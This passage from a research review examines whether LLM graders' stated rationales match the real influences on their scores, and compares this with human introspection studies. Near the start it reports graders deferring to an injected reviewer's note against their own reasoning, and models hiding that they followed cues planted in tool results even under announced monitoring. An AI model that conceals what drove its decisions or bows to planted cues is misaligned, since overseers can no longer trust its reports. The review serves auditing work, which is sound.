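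Brown and colleagues had another model compare each grader's records with and without the note. For the two Claude graders, it classified 67% and 75% of the harmful changes as cases in which the grader reached the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. Someone reading the full record could notice that the verdict contradicted the evidence. These graders had already checked the work themselves, though it is fair to consider a confident expert's opinion. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that named a reviewer without giving an opinion had no more effect than a placebo of the same length, whereas the older graders reacted to bare labels such as "expert".

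Where a cue appears may also affect whether a model discloses it. Gema and colleagues placed the same statement of a user's preference either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as the output of an email search. When the preference came from the tool, all 15 reasoning models they tested were less likely to say they had decided to follow it. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. The models were answering questions, not grading, but graders that look up files and records also receive many cues through tools.

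The rates also depended on the scorer. Gema and colleagues had two models read the same reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Luna found more stated decisions than Claude Haiku 4.5 did for each of the 15 models. Acknowledgement rates from studies with different scorers are therefore not comparable, and an auditor should check a sample by hand.

All these tests begin with a cue that a researcher thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for cues. Their system has a language model propose features that might influence a set of decisions, then keeps those that tests show have an effect but that the reasoning never gives as a justification. Across seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, it found known biases, such as gender and race, and previously unreported ones, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality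 of the writing. An auditor could use the same procedure to list influences that a grader's rationales leave out, though it would miss any feature that the proposing model didn't suggest.

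## Do the rubric and the stated standards of quality explain the scores?

Rationales rarely mention author names or dates, but they regularly mention criteria that belong in a rubric, such as correctness and clarity. A grader can name these criteria without basing its verdict on them. One test is whether the grader's own scores on the criteria predict its overall verdicts. Another is whether the verdict changes after someone edits the text to do better or worse on one criterion.

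### Predicting the verdict from the criterion scores

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, introduced a measure for the first check, called schematic adherence. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a grader compares a model's answer with a baseline answer. The grader judged which answer was better for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considered how much each criterion should matter for that kind of question, and gave an overall verdict. The researchers converted all six judgments to a scale from 1 to 5 and fitted this model to each grader's verdicts:

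o = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄ + w₅f₅ + error

Here o is the overall verdict, each f is a criterion score, each w is its fitted weight and b is a constant. Schematic adherence is the share of variance in the verdicts that the model explains:

R² = 1 − [sum of (o − predicted o)²] / [sum of (o − average o)²]

An R² of 0.74 means that the predictions' squared errors total 26% of what they would be if every prediction were the average verdict. Feuer and colleagues also tried a model that included squares and products of the criterion scores, in case graders combined the scores in a more complicated way. This raised R² by less than 0.04, and the table shows the higher values.

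| Grader | R² |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 0.10–0.13 |

None of these models is current, so the interpretation of the values matters more than the values themselves.

### A low value can be noise

With reasoning off, DeepSeek's rubric leaves about 90% of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) takes this figure at face value and attributes the unexplained share to factors outside the rubric. It calls this share implicit bias and uses it in deciding how much to adjust a grader's scores.

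But the unexplained share of the variance in verdicts also includes random variation. Suppose a grader judges the same pairs twice and its two sets of verdicts correlate at 0.6. Only 60% of the variance is then stable. If the rest is unrelated to the criterion scores, R² cannot exceed 0.6, however closely the grader follows its rubric.

Some noise can come from the software that reads the grader's output, which recorded "no preference" when it failed to find a score. If it found all five criterion scores but missed the overall verdict, it would pair five clear preferences with a neutral verdict. A grader that often got the format wrong could therefore have a low R² even if its judgement was sound.

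R² also depends on which answers the grader scores. If the answers are all about equally good, noise makes up more of the variance. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use model graders, differences between ten current frontier models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four sets of questions.

A grader can also have a lower R² because it follows its instructions. The Arena-Hard prompt instructed graders to consider the weights for each kind of question, but the regression used one set of weights for all of them. Suppose a grader's verdict always equals its correctness score on factual questions and its style score on creative ones. If there are equal numbers of each, and the two scores are independent and have the same variance, the regression would explain only half the variance in the verdicts, although the criterion scores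 determine every verdict. This probably isn't the main reason for DeepSeek's low value, because the criterion scores in the study were closely correlated, so it would hardly matter which one determined the verdict.

To separate these explanations, an auditor can have the grader judge every pair several times and average the results. If noise was the problem, R² should rise. If it stays low, the auditor can fit separate weights for each kind of question. If that doesn't help either, the auditor can check whether a feature such as length predicts the remaining errors, and then test that feature by perturbation.

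Feuer and colleagues found that the criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variance in the benchmark's final ranking of models, which fits the noise explanation. They argue that converting verdicts into a ranking hides uncertainty. It does, but much of the noise would also cancel out over 500 questions. The result is weak evidence for the noise explanation, though, because a model that does better on one criterion usually does better on the others, and probably on any hidden criterion too.

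### A high value can be a single impression

A grader can get a perfect R² without applying any of its criteria separately, so GPT-4o-mini's higher R² of 0.74 doesn't show that it applies them separately. If a halo effect leads a grader to give each answer the same score on every criterion and overall, such as 7 for the bread answer's accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and overall quality, its criterion scores will predict its overall scores exactly.

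Feuer and colleagues found signs that a grader's overall impression shapes its criterion scores. The correlation between most pairs of criteria, averaged over their four graders, was above 0.93, even though qualities such as correctness and conciseness are quite different. This is hard to reconcile with the low R² values, because an impression strong enough to produce all five criterion scores should usually produce the overall verdict too. Both results could hold if the software misread overall verdicts more often than criterion scores, or if the correlations were calculated from models' average scores, in which noise largely cancels out.

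An earlier study of news summaries, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao et al., 2024), found that GPT-3.5's scores on different criteria were more closely correlated with each other than human experts' scores were. GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different criterion better than their scores for the same one. Random error in the human scores may explain part of the difference in correlation between criteria, because random error lowers correlations and the researchers reduced it in GPT-3.5's scores by sampling them several times.

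They therefore designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at a single criterion. In one example, an edit misspells a few words in a short summary, which should lower its scores for grammar and for fluency, which includes grammar, but not for informativeness. Another edit puts the sentences in the wrong order, which should affect coherence but not grammar. GPT-4 wrote most of the edits, and human annotators checked which criteria they should affect. Hu and colleagues found that the graders, including GPT-4, the strongest they tested, confused the criteria with one another.

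An auditor can run the same test on a current grader. If adding a factual error lowers the scores for accuracy and style by the same amount, the style score isn't measuring style alone, and a rationale that cites poor style may be describing the error. Checking that the grader gives the same scores every time won't reveal this problem. Chen and colleagues, who tested graders on overstated claims, also proved that a grader's reliability and validity place no limits on each other.

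### Reversing the numbers on the scale

A rubric usually describes what each score means. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tests whether graders follow these descriptions by reversing the numbers attached to them so that, for example, 1 rather than 5 means "excellent" on a five-point scale. Subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it to the original scale, where it should match the original score if the grader follows the descriptions.

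Graders sometimes change their scores even when the rubric stays the same, so the researchers calculated:

deficit = agreement between two runs with the original rubric − agreement between the original and reversed rubrics

On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score under both rubrics 80.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9% of the time. With an unchanged rubric, Gemma repeated its score 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversing the numbers therefore reduced Gemma's agreement by about 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by about 4, so Gemma was less robust to the reversal.

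The researchers tested seven graders on five benchmarks, giving 35 pairings. The deficit was positive in 34 pairings, and in 30 it exceeded the 2 percentage points the researchers allowed for ordinary noise. The largest deficit was 33 percentage points, for Gemma on a ten-point scale. The numbering of a scale therefore affects many scores and is unlikely to be mentioned in a rationale.

The graders may have judged the answers correctly and then written the wrong numbers, because a higher number is better in nearly all the ratings they would have seen in training. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) supports this possibility. It traced graders' internal processing and found that much of their inconsistency between answer formats arises in a final stage that puts the judgement into the required format. An auditor could look for such errors by asking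 for a rationale with each reversed score. If the rationale describes an answer as excellent but the score means "poor", the rationale may be the better record of the grader's judgement.

Reversed scales also seem to make graders less consistent. On a subset of the news summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated its score 90.2% of the time with the original rubric and 86.6% with the reversed one. Adjusting for this lowered its deficit only slightly, from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

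The deficit also varied between criteria. On news summaries, six of the seven graders had their smallest deficit for consistency (agreement with the source article) and their largest for coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that graders are steadier when they can check a text against a source, but only as a hypothesis, since other criteria didn't fit the pattern.

Averaging the scores from both directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually by a small amount. This is an easy precaution, but even a grader that adapts perfectly to a reversed scale might not be applying its criteria. It could be scoring answers purely by length, for example.

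The rubric may also leave open how strict the grader should be. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as graders. When the models marked answers as right or wrong, more detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, while accuracy rarely changed much. When they rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences instead, changing the scale alone shifted measured bias by up to 0.93 points. The researchers still consider these graders broadly trustworthy in aggregate. But to explain a particular score, an auditor needs to know how strictly the grader applies its criteria as well as what they are.

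### Praise for vocabulary

When a prompt gives only loose headings such as "craft" and "voice", the grader has to supply most of the standards itself. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) looked for these standards in DeepSeek R1's reasoning and then tested them. The model rated 30 texts, from the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to anonymous forum posts. Its reasoning about the better texts often praised "precise vocabulary" and "word choice".

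Moëll then took five famous passages, by Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, and weakened each one in several ways. DeepSeek R1 scored every version out of 10 in five separate runs. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores the least, by 0.41 points on average. The average drop was 0.56 points for removing imagery, 1.99 for flattening the rhythm, 2.34 for making the voice generic and 2.78 for simplifying the sentence structure. In a single run with QwQ-32B, scores dropped 0.40 points for simpler vocabulary, 3.2 for simpler structure and 4.5 for a generic voice.

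Moëll concludes that DeepSeek R1 describes vocabulary as important but that vocabulary has relatively little effect on its scores. An auditor who ranked the model's criteria by how often its explanations praised them would probably have ranked vocabulary too high. But simpler words did lower the scores, so vocabulary was a real reason for them. The explanations also never gave a point value for vocabulary, and frequent praise doesn't amount to a claim that it carries a large weight.

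The edits also differed in size. In Moëll's example from *Beloved*, the vocabulary edit changes "spiteful" to "mean" and "venom" to "anger", and drops a clause about the children. The voice edit rewrites every sentence, so a larger loss from it could reflect the amount of text changed. Moëll made all the edits by hand, and someone else might have simplified the vocabulary more drastically. The comparison would be fairer if the edits changed the same amount of text. A group of human readers would also help, because they too might object more to a rewritten passage of Woolf than to a few plainer words.

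Five passages are too few to establish general weights. Making the voice generic lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4, so choosing different authors could have changed the average considerably. Moëll's confidence intervals don't reflect this, because Moëll calculated them as if the 25 results for each edit were independent, when they come from five runs on the same five passages.

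In the first part of the study, DeepSeek R1 also recognised some of the texts, naming the author or work in its reasoning for four of the five literary passages. Recognition may have kept scores high after the vocabulary edits, since *Beloved* is still recognisable with two words changed. The author's reputation would then act like the author labels in the cue experiments, except that the model supplies the label itself. Moëll thinks recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other edits to the same passages lowered the scores sharply. But those edits may also have made the passages harder to recognise. Moëll recommends repeating the test with accomplished writing by less famous authors, which would help show how much recognition affects the scores.

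### Feedback that follows the edits

*Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024), an older study of essay grading, found a closer match between what a grader wrote and what affected its scores. The researchers compared the rubrics of several English tests and found that all of them emphasised accuracy, complexity of language, and organisation. The researchers then edited essays by English learners to change one of these qualities at a time, and had several models grade the edited essays.

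They also asked GPT-4 Turbo for feedback on 200 pairs of original and edited essays. Three annotators read only the feedback and tried to detect the edit. The table compares the detection rates with the changes in GPT-4 Turbo's scores, which range from 1 to 5.

| Edit | Change in score | Detected from feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct all errors | +0.92 | 72% |
| Misspell words | −0.80 | 68% |
| Swap words within sentences | −0.80 | 80% |
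| Make the language more complex | +0.66 | 100% |
| Introduce subject–verb errors | −0.35 | 48% |
| Shuffle sentences across the essay | −0.29 | 20% |
| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | −0.24 | 40% |
| Simplify the language | −0.24 | 32% |

The four edits that changed the scores most were also the four that annotators detected most often, as we would expect if the feedback reflected the grader's criteria. But the two columns come from different sets of essays, and the grader saw example essays before giving feedback but not before scoring. The result also doesn't contradict Moëll's, because the edits that made the language simpler or more complex changed vocabulary and sentence structure together.

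The match could also arise without self-knowledge. A model asked for feedback on an essay full of spelling mistakes will probably mention them, whether or not they affected the score. Detection rates for shuffled sentences were low because GPT-4 Turbo often criticised the organisation of the original essays too. Its feedback therefore changed little when the organisation got worse, and such a common criticism reveals little about any one score.

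Wang, Hu and Zhao also showed that agreement with human graders is a poor test of which criteria a model uses. They trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on human grades, and it agreed with human raters much better than GPT-4 Turbo did (0.74 against 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). But shuffling all the sentences in an essay lowered the score BERT gave it by an average of only 0.01 points, so BERT had apparently learned to match the human grades while almost ignoring organisation.

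More recent evidence of such a match is limited. One example is Zhao and colleagues' tests of citations, where GPT-5.5's rationales mentioned a feature that other edits confirmed had affected its verdicts.

### Acting on the rationale's advice

Rationales often describe what an answer lacks, so the auditor can test a stated criterion more directly by revising the answer to supply what is missing and having the grader score it again in a fresh conversation. If the grader uses that criterion, the score should rise.

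Suppose the 110-word bread answer gets a 6, and the rationale is that it doesn't explain why dough needs time to rise. The auditor adds that explanation and trims the wording elsewhere to keep the answer at 110 words. As a control, the auditor also revises the original answer using the rationale for a different answer. If the rationales identify what lowered the scores, then over many answers, revisions based on an answer's own rationale should raise scores more than revisions based on another answer's rationale. If both raise scores equally, the rationales may contain only general writing advice.

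When a revision fails to raise the score, the stated reason may still be true. Arunkumar gives an example from public housing, in which a family is denied because its assets are above the limit and because it owns a suitable home. Either fact alone would disqualify it. Gemma-4-12B cited the assets as the reason for the denial, which was true, but the housing authority would still have to turn the family down if it reduced its assets and applied again.

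Acting on an explanation of a denial can change the decision only if the explanation cites at least one fact from every independent reason for the denial. Arunkumar calculated how often one correct reason would be enough under seven sets of rules for public benefits and computer access. Under six of them, at least 95% of the denials with two or more independent reasons could not be changed by acting on any one reason alone. Across 20 models, the correctness of an explanation for such a denial barely predicted whether acting on it could change the decision. Using correctness to pick the workable explanation from a pair would have given the right answer 49% of the time.

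Most scores change by degrees, so correcting one fault will often raise the score a little. But each of several faults can be enough on its own to keep a score low, as with the answer that was both wrong and rude. The auditor should therefore ask the grader for every reason, then correct the faults separately and together. If the score rises only when the auditor corrects all of them, each fault may have been a real reason for the low score.

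The result also depends on who makes the revision. Arunkumar had 13 models, including GPT-6 Luna, explain denials to the applicants. Depending on the model, between 37% and 95% of the explanations cited facts that could have reversed the decision if changed in the right way, but the advice worked exactly as written in only 8% to 56%. A skilled reviser may fill in what the advice leaves out and make a vague rationale look more accurate than it is, so the reviser should follow the advice literally.

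These denials came from written rules, not from the models' own judgement. Arunkumar also cites earlier studies in which models proposed changes meant to reverse their own decisions. The changes often failed to do so, though larger models did better.

A successful revision can also mislead. A rationale that lists every possible fault will include the real ones, so the auditor should also check how many of the suggested changes have no effect. If a grader rewards length, any advice to add material will appear to work, so the revised bread answer has to stay at 110 words.

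## What people know about the reasons for their own judgements

Psychologists compared people's explanations with the real influences on their judgements long before model graders existed. Their research produced the main method for distinguishing self-knowledge from a good guess. It also provides a human baseline, since a grader's unfaithful rationale looks less damning if people explain their own judgements no better.

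### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot say what influenced a judgement. On their account, people who are asked to explain a judgement work out what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with other people, rather than remembering how they reached it. Their explanations are therefore sometimes right, but only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

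The best-known evidence comes from a study presented as a consumer survey. Researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

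Another of their experiments is closer to grading because it involved judging a text. They had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out changed the average rating of the scene's emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had read a version without it predicted much the same effect as those students reported. The students apparently cited the description because it was a plausible reason to find the scene upsetting.

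People can also get cause and effect backwards. Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other, but his appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same. Most people who saw the warm version found these three features attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating, which is a halo effect. But people who saw the cold version denied that disliking the teacher had affected their ratings of his features, and others who saw it said his features had made them like him less. Similarly, when a model grader's rationale attributes a low score to poor style, the grader's low opinion of the answer could be what made the style seem poor.

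These experiments don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in general. The researchers looked for situations in which people would misreport their reasons, though their own predictions about which features would matter were mostly wrong. They also acknowledged that the influence they tested may have been one of several, and that people could be right to name another as more important. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly.

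### The job applicant and the outsiders

An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows (1977), which Nisbett and Wilson describe, tested the second and third claims more directly. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things. The file either described the applicant as attractive or didn't mention her looks, and either gave her excellent academic credentials or none. Some versions said that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and some said that she had been in a serious car accident. The researchers also told some readers that they would meet her.

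The readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. They then reported how each of the five factors had affected each rating. Because the researchers had varied the factors, they could calculate each factor's real effect by comparing average ratings with and without it.

A second group of people never saw a file. The researchers asked them questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive. Their guesses were very close to the readers' reports.

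| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about what affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses correlated even better with the real effects, at 0.98. The readers' accuracy therefore need not reflect self-knowledge, since both groups could have relied on the common knowledge that good credentials suggest intelligence. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports bore little relation to the real effects, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes.

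Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report of their own reasons, even if accurate, shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. This comparison is the outsider control. If a grader says it cares most about accuracy and least about length, the control is to check whether someone who had never seen the grader's verdicts would have said the same about it.

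When a person and an outsider both give the right reason for the person's judgement, the outsider control can't show whether the person has self-knowledge. A driver who says she stopped because the light turned red knows why she stopped, even though any bystander would have guessed it. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected to treating the similarity between participants and observers as evidence that participants lack access to their own reasons, and the objection is reasonable in cases like the driver's. Shared mistakes are more informative, because someone with access to the real reasons should avoid them at least sometimes. The most useful questions are therefore those on which the obvious guess is wrong.

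The correlations are also less precise than they look, because each one compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each factor. If the five factors were a random sample of possible influences, a correlation of 0.14 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.85 to 0.91. The close match between reports and guesses on all four judgements is better evidence than any single correlation.

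### What averages can hide

Smith and Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that Nisbett and Wilson's position couldn't be falsified, since a wrong report counted as evidence that people lack access to their reasons and a correct one counted as a theory that happened to be right. The outsider control partly answers this objection, because reports that were consistently more accurate than outsiders' would count against the position.

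Their statistical objection is harder to answer. Nisbett and Bellows compared average reports with average effects, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader correctly reports the effect on their own judgement. The average effect and the average report are both zero, so the averages don't show that every reader was right.

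Smith and Miller reanalysed the data person by person and found small but significant correlations, according to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983). Readers who said a factor had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings. This could be self-knowledge, but readers might also have reasoned backwards from their ratings. Someone who remembers rating the applicant as very likeable could infer that her good qualities must have helped.

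Each reader in that experiment saw only one version of the file, so she could not see how the coffee had changed her rating. Critics thought it unfair to expect people to report an effect under these conditions. Nisbett and his colleague Ross answered that the same is true in everyday life, since nobody meets two teachers who are identical except that one is warm and the other cold. They also pointed out that people who see several versions can work out the effect by watching their own behaviour, as an outsider could.

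Later studies had each person make many judgements, so that researchers could calculate the effects for that person. MacCoun's review describes conflicting results:

- White (1980) had people rate 32 fictitious people. Those who reported their reasons immediately were more accurate on three of five traits than those who waited a week. The difference disappeared when White averaged across people.
- Wright and Rip (1981) had 140 high-school students and their parents rank hypothetical colleges. They described their own priorities more accurately than their relatives did, although the relatives knew them well and had ranked the same colleges.
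- Weiss and Brown had women record their moods and possible influences, such as the weather, every day for two months. The women's reports of what had affected their moods differed greatly from the statistical estimates, and outsiders gave almost identical reports.

One possible explanation is that people ranking colleges consider a list of facts and decide how much each should count, but people don't decide what mood to be in. If so, how accurately people report their reasons depends partly on how they made the judgement. MacCoun tested a related idea by asking some participants to think aloud or pay close attention while they evaluated descriptions of 32 people. Their later reports were somewhat accurate, but the instructions made no significant difference to accuracy.

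Beauvois and Cambon repeated part of the job-applicant experiment with 96 business students in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity* (1997) and found a much larger difference. They told half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant and the other half to memorise as many details as they could. Both groups then judged her and reported how three facts had affected their judgements. The correlation between reported and real effects was 0.25 for the students who formed an impression and 0.97 for those who memorised details.

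The two groups gave similar reports, with a correlation of 0.85, but made different judgements, so the closer match among students who memorised the details doesn't show that memorising improved their insight. Students who formed an impression liked the applicant more when she had spilled the coffee, which hardly anyone would expect. Students who memorised the details showed no such effect, and their judgements mostly followed the common theories that both groups reported. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that these students had formed no impression while reading, so they applied those theories when they had to judge the applicant. Their reports would then match their judgements because the same theories had produced both.

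This is still a comparison of averages, so Smith and Miller's objection applies. But it shows a second way to make an explanation accurate. These instructions left the explanation much the same and changed the judgement to fit it, whereas an auditor usually hopes for a better explanation of the same judgement.

### Which reports to trust

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon tried to specify when people's reports are reliable. They argued that people can report what they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory, and may still be able to retrieve some of it soon afterwards. But if people never paid attention to the information the researcher wants, they have to infer it.

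Questions about reasons often ask for information the person never attended to. A shopper comparing stockings notices the fabric and not where each pair lies on the table, so she can only guess how position affected her choice. General questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" have a similar problem, because the person has to summarise many occasions from a selective memory. Ericsson and Simon therefore accepted that the reports in Nisbett and Wilson's studies were inaccurate, but attributed this to the questions rather than to a general inability to report one's thoughts.

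They also explained why some answers are better evidence than others. Someone who says that they broke a problem into smaller goals might only be describing what people usually do. If they immediately name goals that fit the problem and match other evidence of how they solved it, their answer is harder to explain unless they remember. By the same reasoning, an essay marker who remarks while reading that the third paragraph contradicts the first gives better evidence than one who later says, "I value coherence".

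Thinking aloud can change how well people do a task. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested it on 24 students doing four kinds of task. Compared with working silently, thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added numbers in their heads. Ericsson and Simon's theory could explain the drop in addition, which relies heavily on short-term memory, but it predicted no such effect for the gambles. When the students worked silently and described their thoughts afterwards, they forgot or made up a substantial amount in all four tasks. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check the validity of verbal reports by experiment instead of relying on a theory to guarantee it.

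*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, makes a different objection to the usual reading of the stocking experiment. It argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A stocking's position on the table is a cause, so a shopper who doesn't mention it may still know how she decided. The paper also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself or looking back on a decision.

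The first distinction helps explain what could have happened in the shop. Perhaps seeing a pair last made it look sheerer, and the shopper chose it for that reason. Her explanation would then be an accurate report of her impression, just as a grader might honestly report that a padded answer seemed thorough. But it still might not predict her next choice, because someone who believed it would expect her to choose the same pair after it moved to the left. An auditor who wants to predict verdicts needs to know what causes them, even if the shopper could not have observed the causes of her own choice.

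### Policy capturing

Policy capturing measures how accurately people report the reasons for their judgements. Researchers have someone judge many cases described by the same features, or cues, and use regression to estimate how much weight each cue carries. They then ask the judge how much each cue mattered and compare the answers with the estimated weights. *Determinants of linear judgment* sets out the standard model, which is a weighted sum of the cues plus an error term. Feuer and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to the verdicts of model graders.

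Researchers can measure the importance of a cue in several ways, which often give different results when cues occur together. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw regression weight, the expected change in the rating when the cue increases by one unit. Researchers need to ask the judge about the same kind of importance they measure, because a feature such as an insult could change a rating a lot but rarely occur.

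A 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that self-insight was poor. The studies it covered mostly involved clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from test scores, or stockbrokers assessing shares from figures such as growth potential. Every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies between the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their judgements.

Nisbett and Wilson were struck instead by how much the judges got right. Almost all the studies found some match between the weights judges reported and the weights they used, and Nisbett and Wilson could find almost no other evidence of accurate self-report. They attributed the match to training, since a clinician learns that a high score on the schizophrenia scale suggests severe illness and could state the appropriate weights before seeing any patients.

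They therefore proposed controls for these studies too. Researchers could ask judges for their weights before showing them the cases, or ask what weights an average colleague would use or what weights they were taught. A judge's report after making the judgements would count as evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that it was more accurate than these other answers.

Suppose a teacher marks 100 essays, and the fitted weights for accuracy, clarity and spelling are 60, 15 and 25 out of 100. The teacher reports 60, 30 and 10, which is off by an average of 10 points. A colleague who hasn't seen any of the marks guesses 65, 30 and 5, which is off by 13.3 points. Someone who assumed equal weights would be off by 17.8 points. The teacher does better than both, but beats the colleague by only 3.3 points. Both the teacher and the colleague underestimate the weight on spelling, perhaps because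 they think it shouldn't matter much.

### Essay markers

The numbers in that example are invented, but the problem with spelling is realistic. Experiments since the 1920s have found that teachers give higher marks to essays with neat handwriting and good mechanics even when the content is identical. In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021) studied how spelling influences the marking of second-language essays, where teachers are supposed to judge spelling and content independently. If an essay with spelling mistakes gets a lower mark for content, the cause may be a halo effect, and a teacher who says "the ideas were weak" could sincerely believe it.

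Length presents the same difficulty for human raters as for model graders. Trained raters' scores correlate strongly with essay length, even when the rubric doesn't mention it. Some researchers consider this a bias. Others think a writer needs a certain length to develop an argument, so length is partly a sign of the quality raters are supposed to assess.

Human marking is the closest parallel to model grading, but research on it mostly measures what affects the marks, not whether markers know this. Markers' general statements may also be a poor guide to what they do. Teachers who describe good writing in similar terms can still pick out different criteria when they think aloud about real essays. An outsider could give the same general description of good writing, so it provides little evidence about how any one teacher marks.

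### A more favourable result

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people know their own criteria. It reports five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A list gave each option's values on nine attributes, such as the size of a home and the traffic nearby, or the quality of a film's plot and dialogue. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and how they had combined the attributes.

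Morris and colleagues criticised earlier research for assuming that everyone weights every attribute by its importance and adds up the results. Only 40% of their participants seemed to do this. The rest used shortcuts, such as choosing on a single attribute. The researchers therefore fitted several models to each person's choices, so that someone who used a shortcut and reported it correctly wouldn't be judged mistaken.

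The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Some of these correlations were easy to achieve, because around half of the participants choosing homes used only one attribute and could score close to 1 just by naming it. Without such people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The averages were also fairly high when the researchers looked only at each person's three most important attributes, at 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42, so people weren't merely identifying the attributes they had ignored. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, but they did better than chance.

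Morris and colleagues also used a more demanding outsider control than Nisbett and Bellows, who had given their outsiders only a summary of each factor. In the Morris study, each observer saw every choice that a particular participant had made, and could earn money by describing that person's weights and method accurately. The participants still described themselves more accurately than the observers did, and more accurately than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

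This is strong evidence that people know something about their choices that an observer can't easily infer, but weaker evidence that they observed themselves choosing. Someone who has always hated noise knows this before seeing the first home, and could report it afterwards without remembering how they made any of the choices. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have such private knowledge and can use it to be more accurate than an observer. Asking participants for their weights before the first choice, as Nisbett and Wilson recommended for policy capturing, would help to separate what people already knew from what they observed while choosing.

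The results also do not contradict the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that participants could see on the screen and had good reason to care about, but not about an option's position on the left or right. People could know exactly how much they valued a large kitchen without knowing that they also favoured one side of the screen.

Grading prose is harder to report on than choosing from such a list. An essay has no given score for clarity, so the grader has to judge how clear it is as well as decide how much weight clarity should have. Checking that weight would not reveal a mistake in judging the essay's clarity. The qualities also overlap, since a disorganised essay is usually unclear, and there is no complete list of what might matter. Researchers studying essays must first find a way to measure clarity, whereas Morris and colleagues could vary nine attributes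 separately and use the displayed values in their regression.

The lower correlations for films partly fit this explanation, since "quality of the plot" is vaguer than the size of a home. But far fewer people in the film study relied on a single attribute, which also made accurate reporting harder.

### Poor insight or the wrong measurements?

People may or may not appear to know their own priorities, depending on what researchers measure. Chen and colleagues showed this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. The 1,396 participants first said how important qualities such as factuality, fluency, creativity and safety were to them. They then started several conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and rated each response from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 29,347 responses from 21 models.

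Chen and colleagues first measured each quality with a feature calculated from the text and designed to match it. By this measure, people who said they gave a quality high priority didn't give higher ratings to responses that scored well on the matching feature. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey hadn't asked about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the features designed to match the survey.

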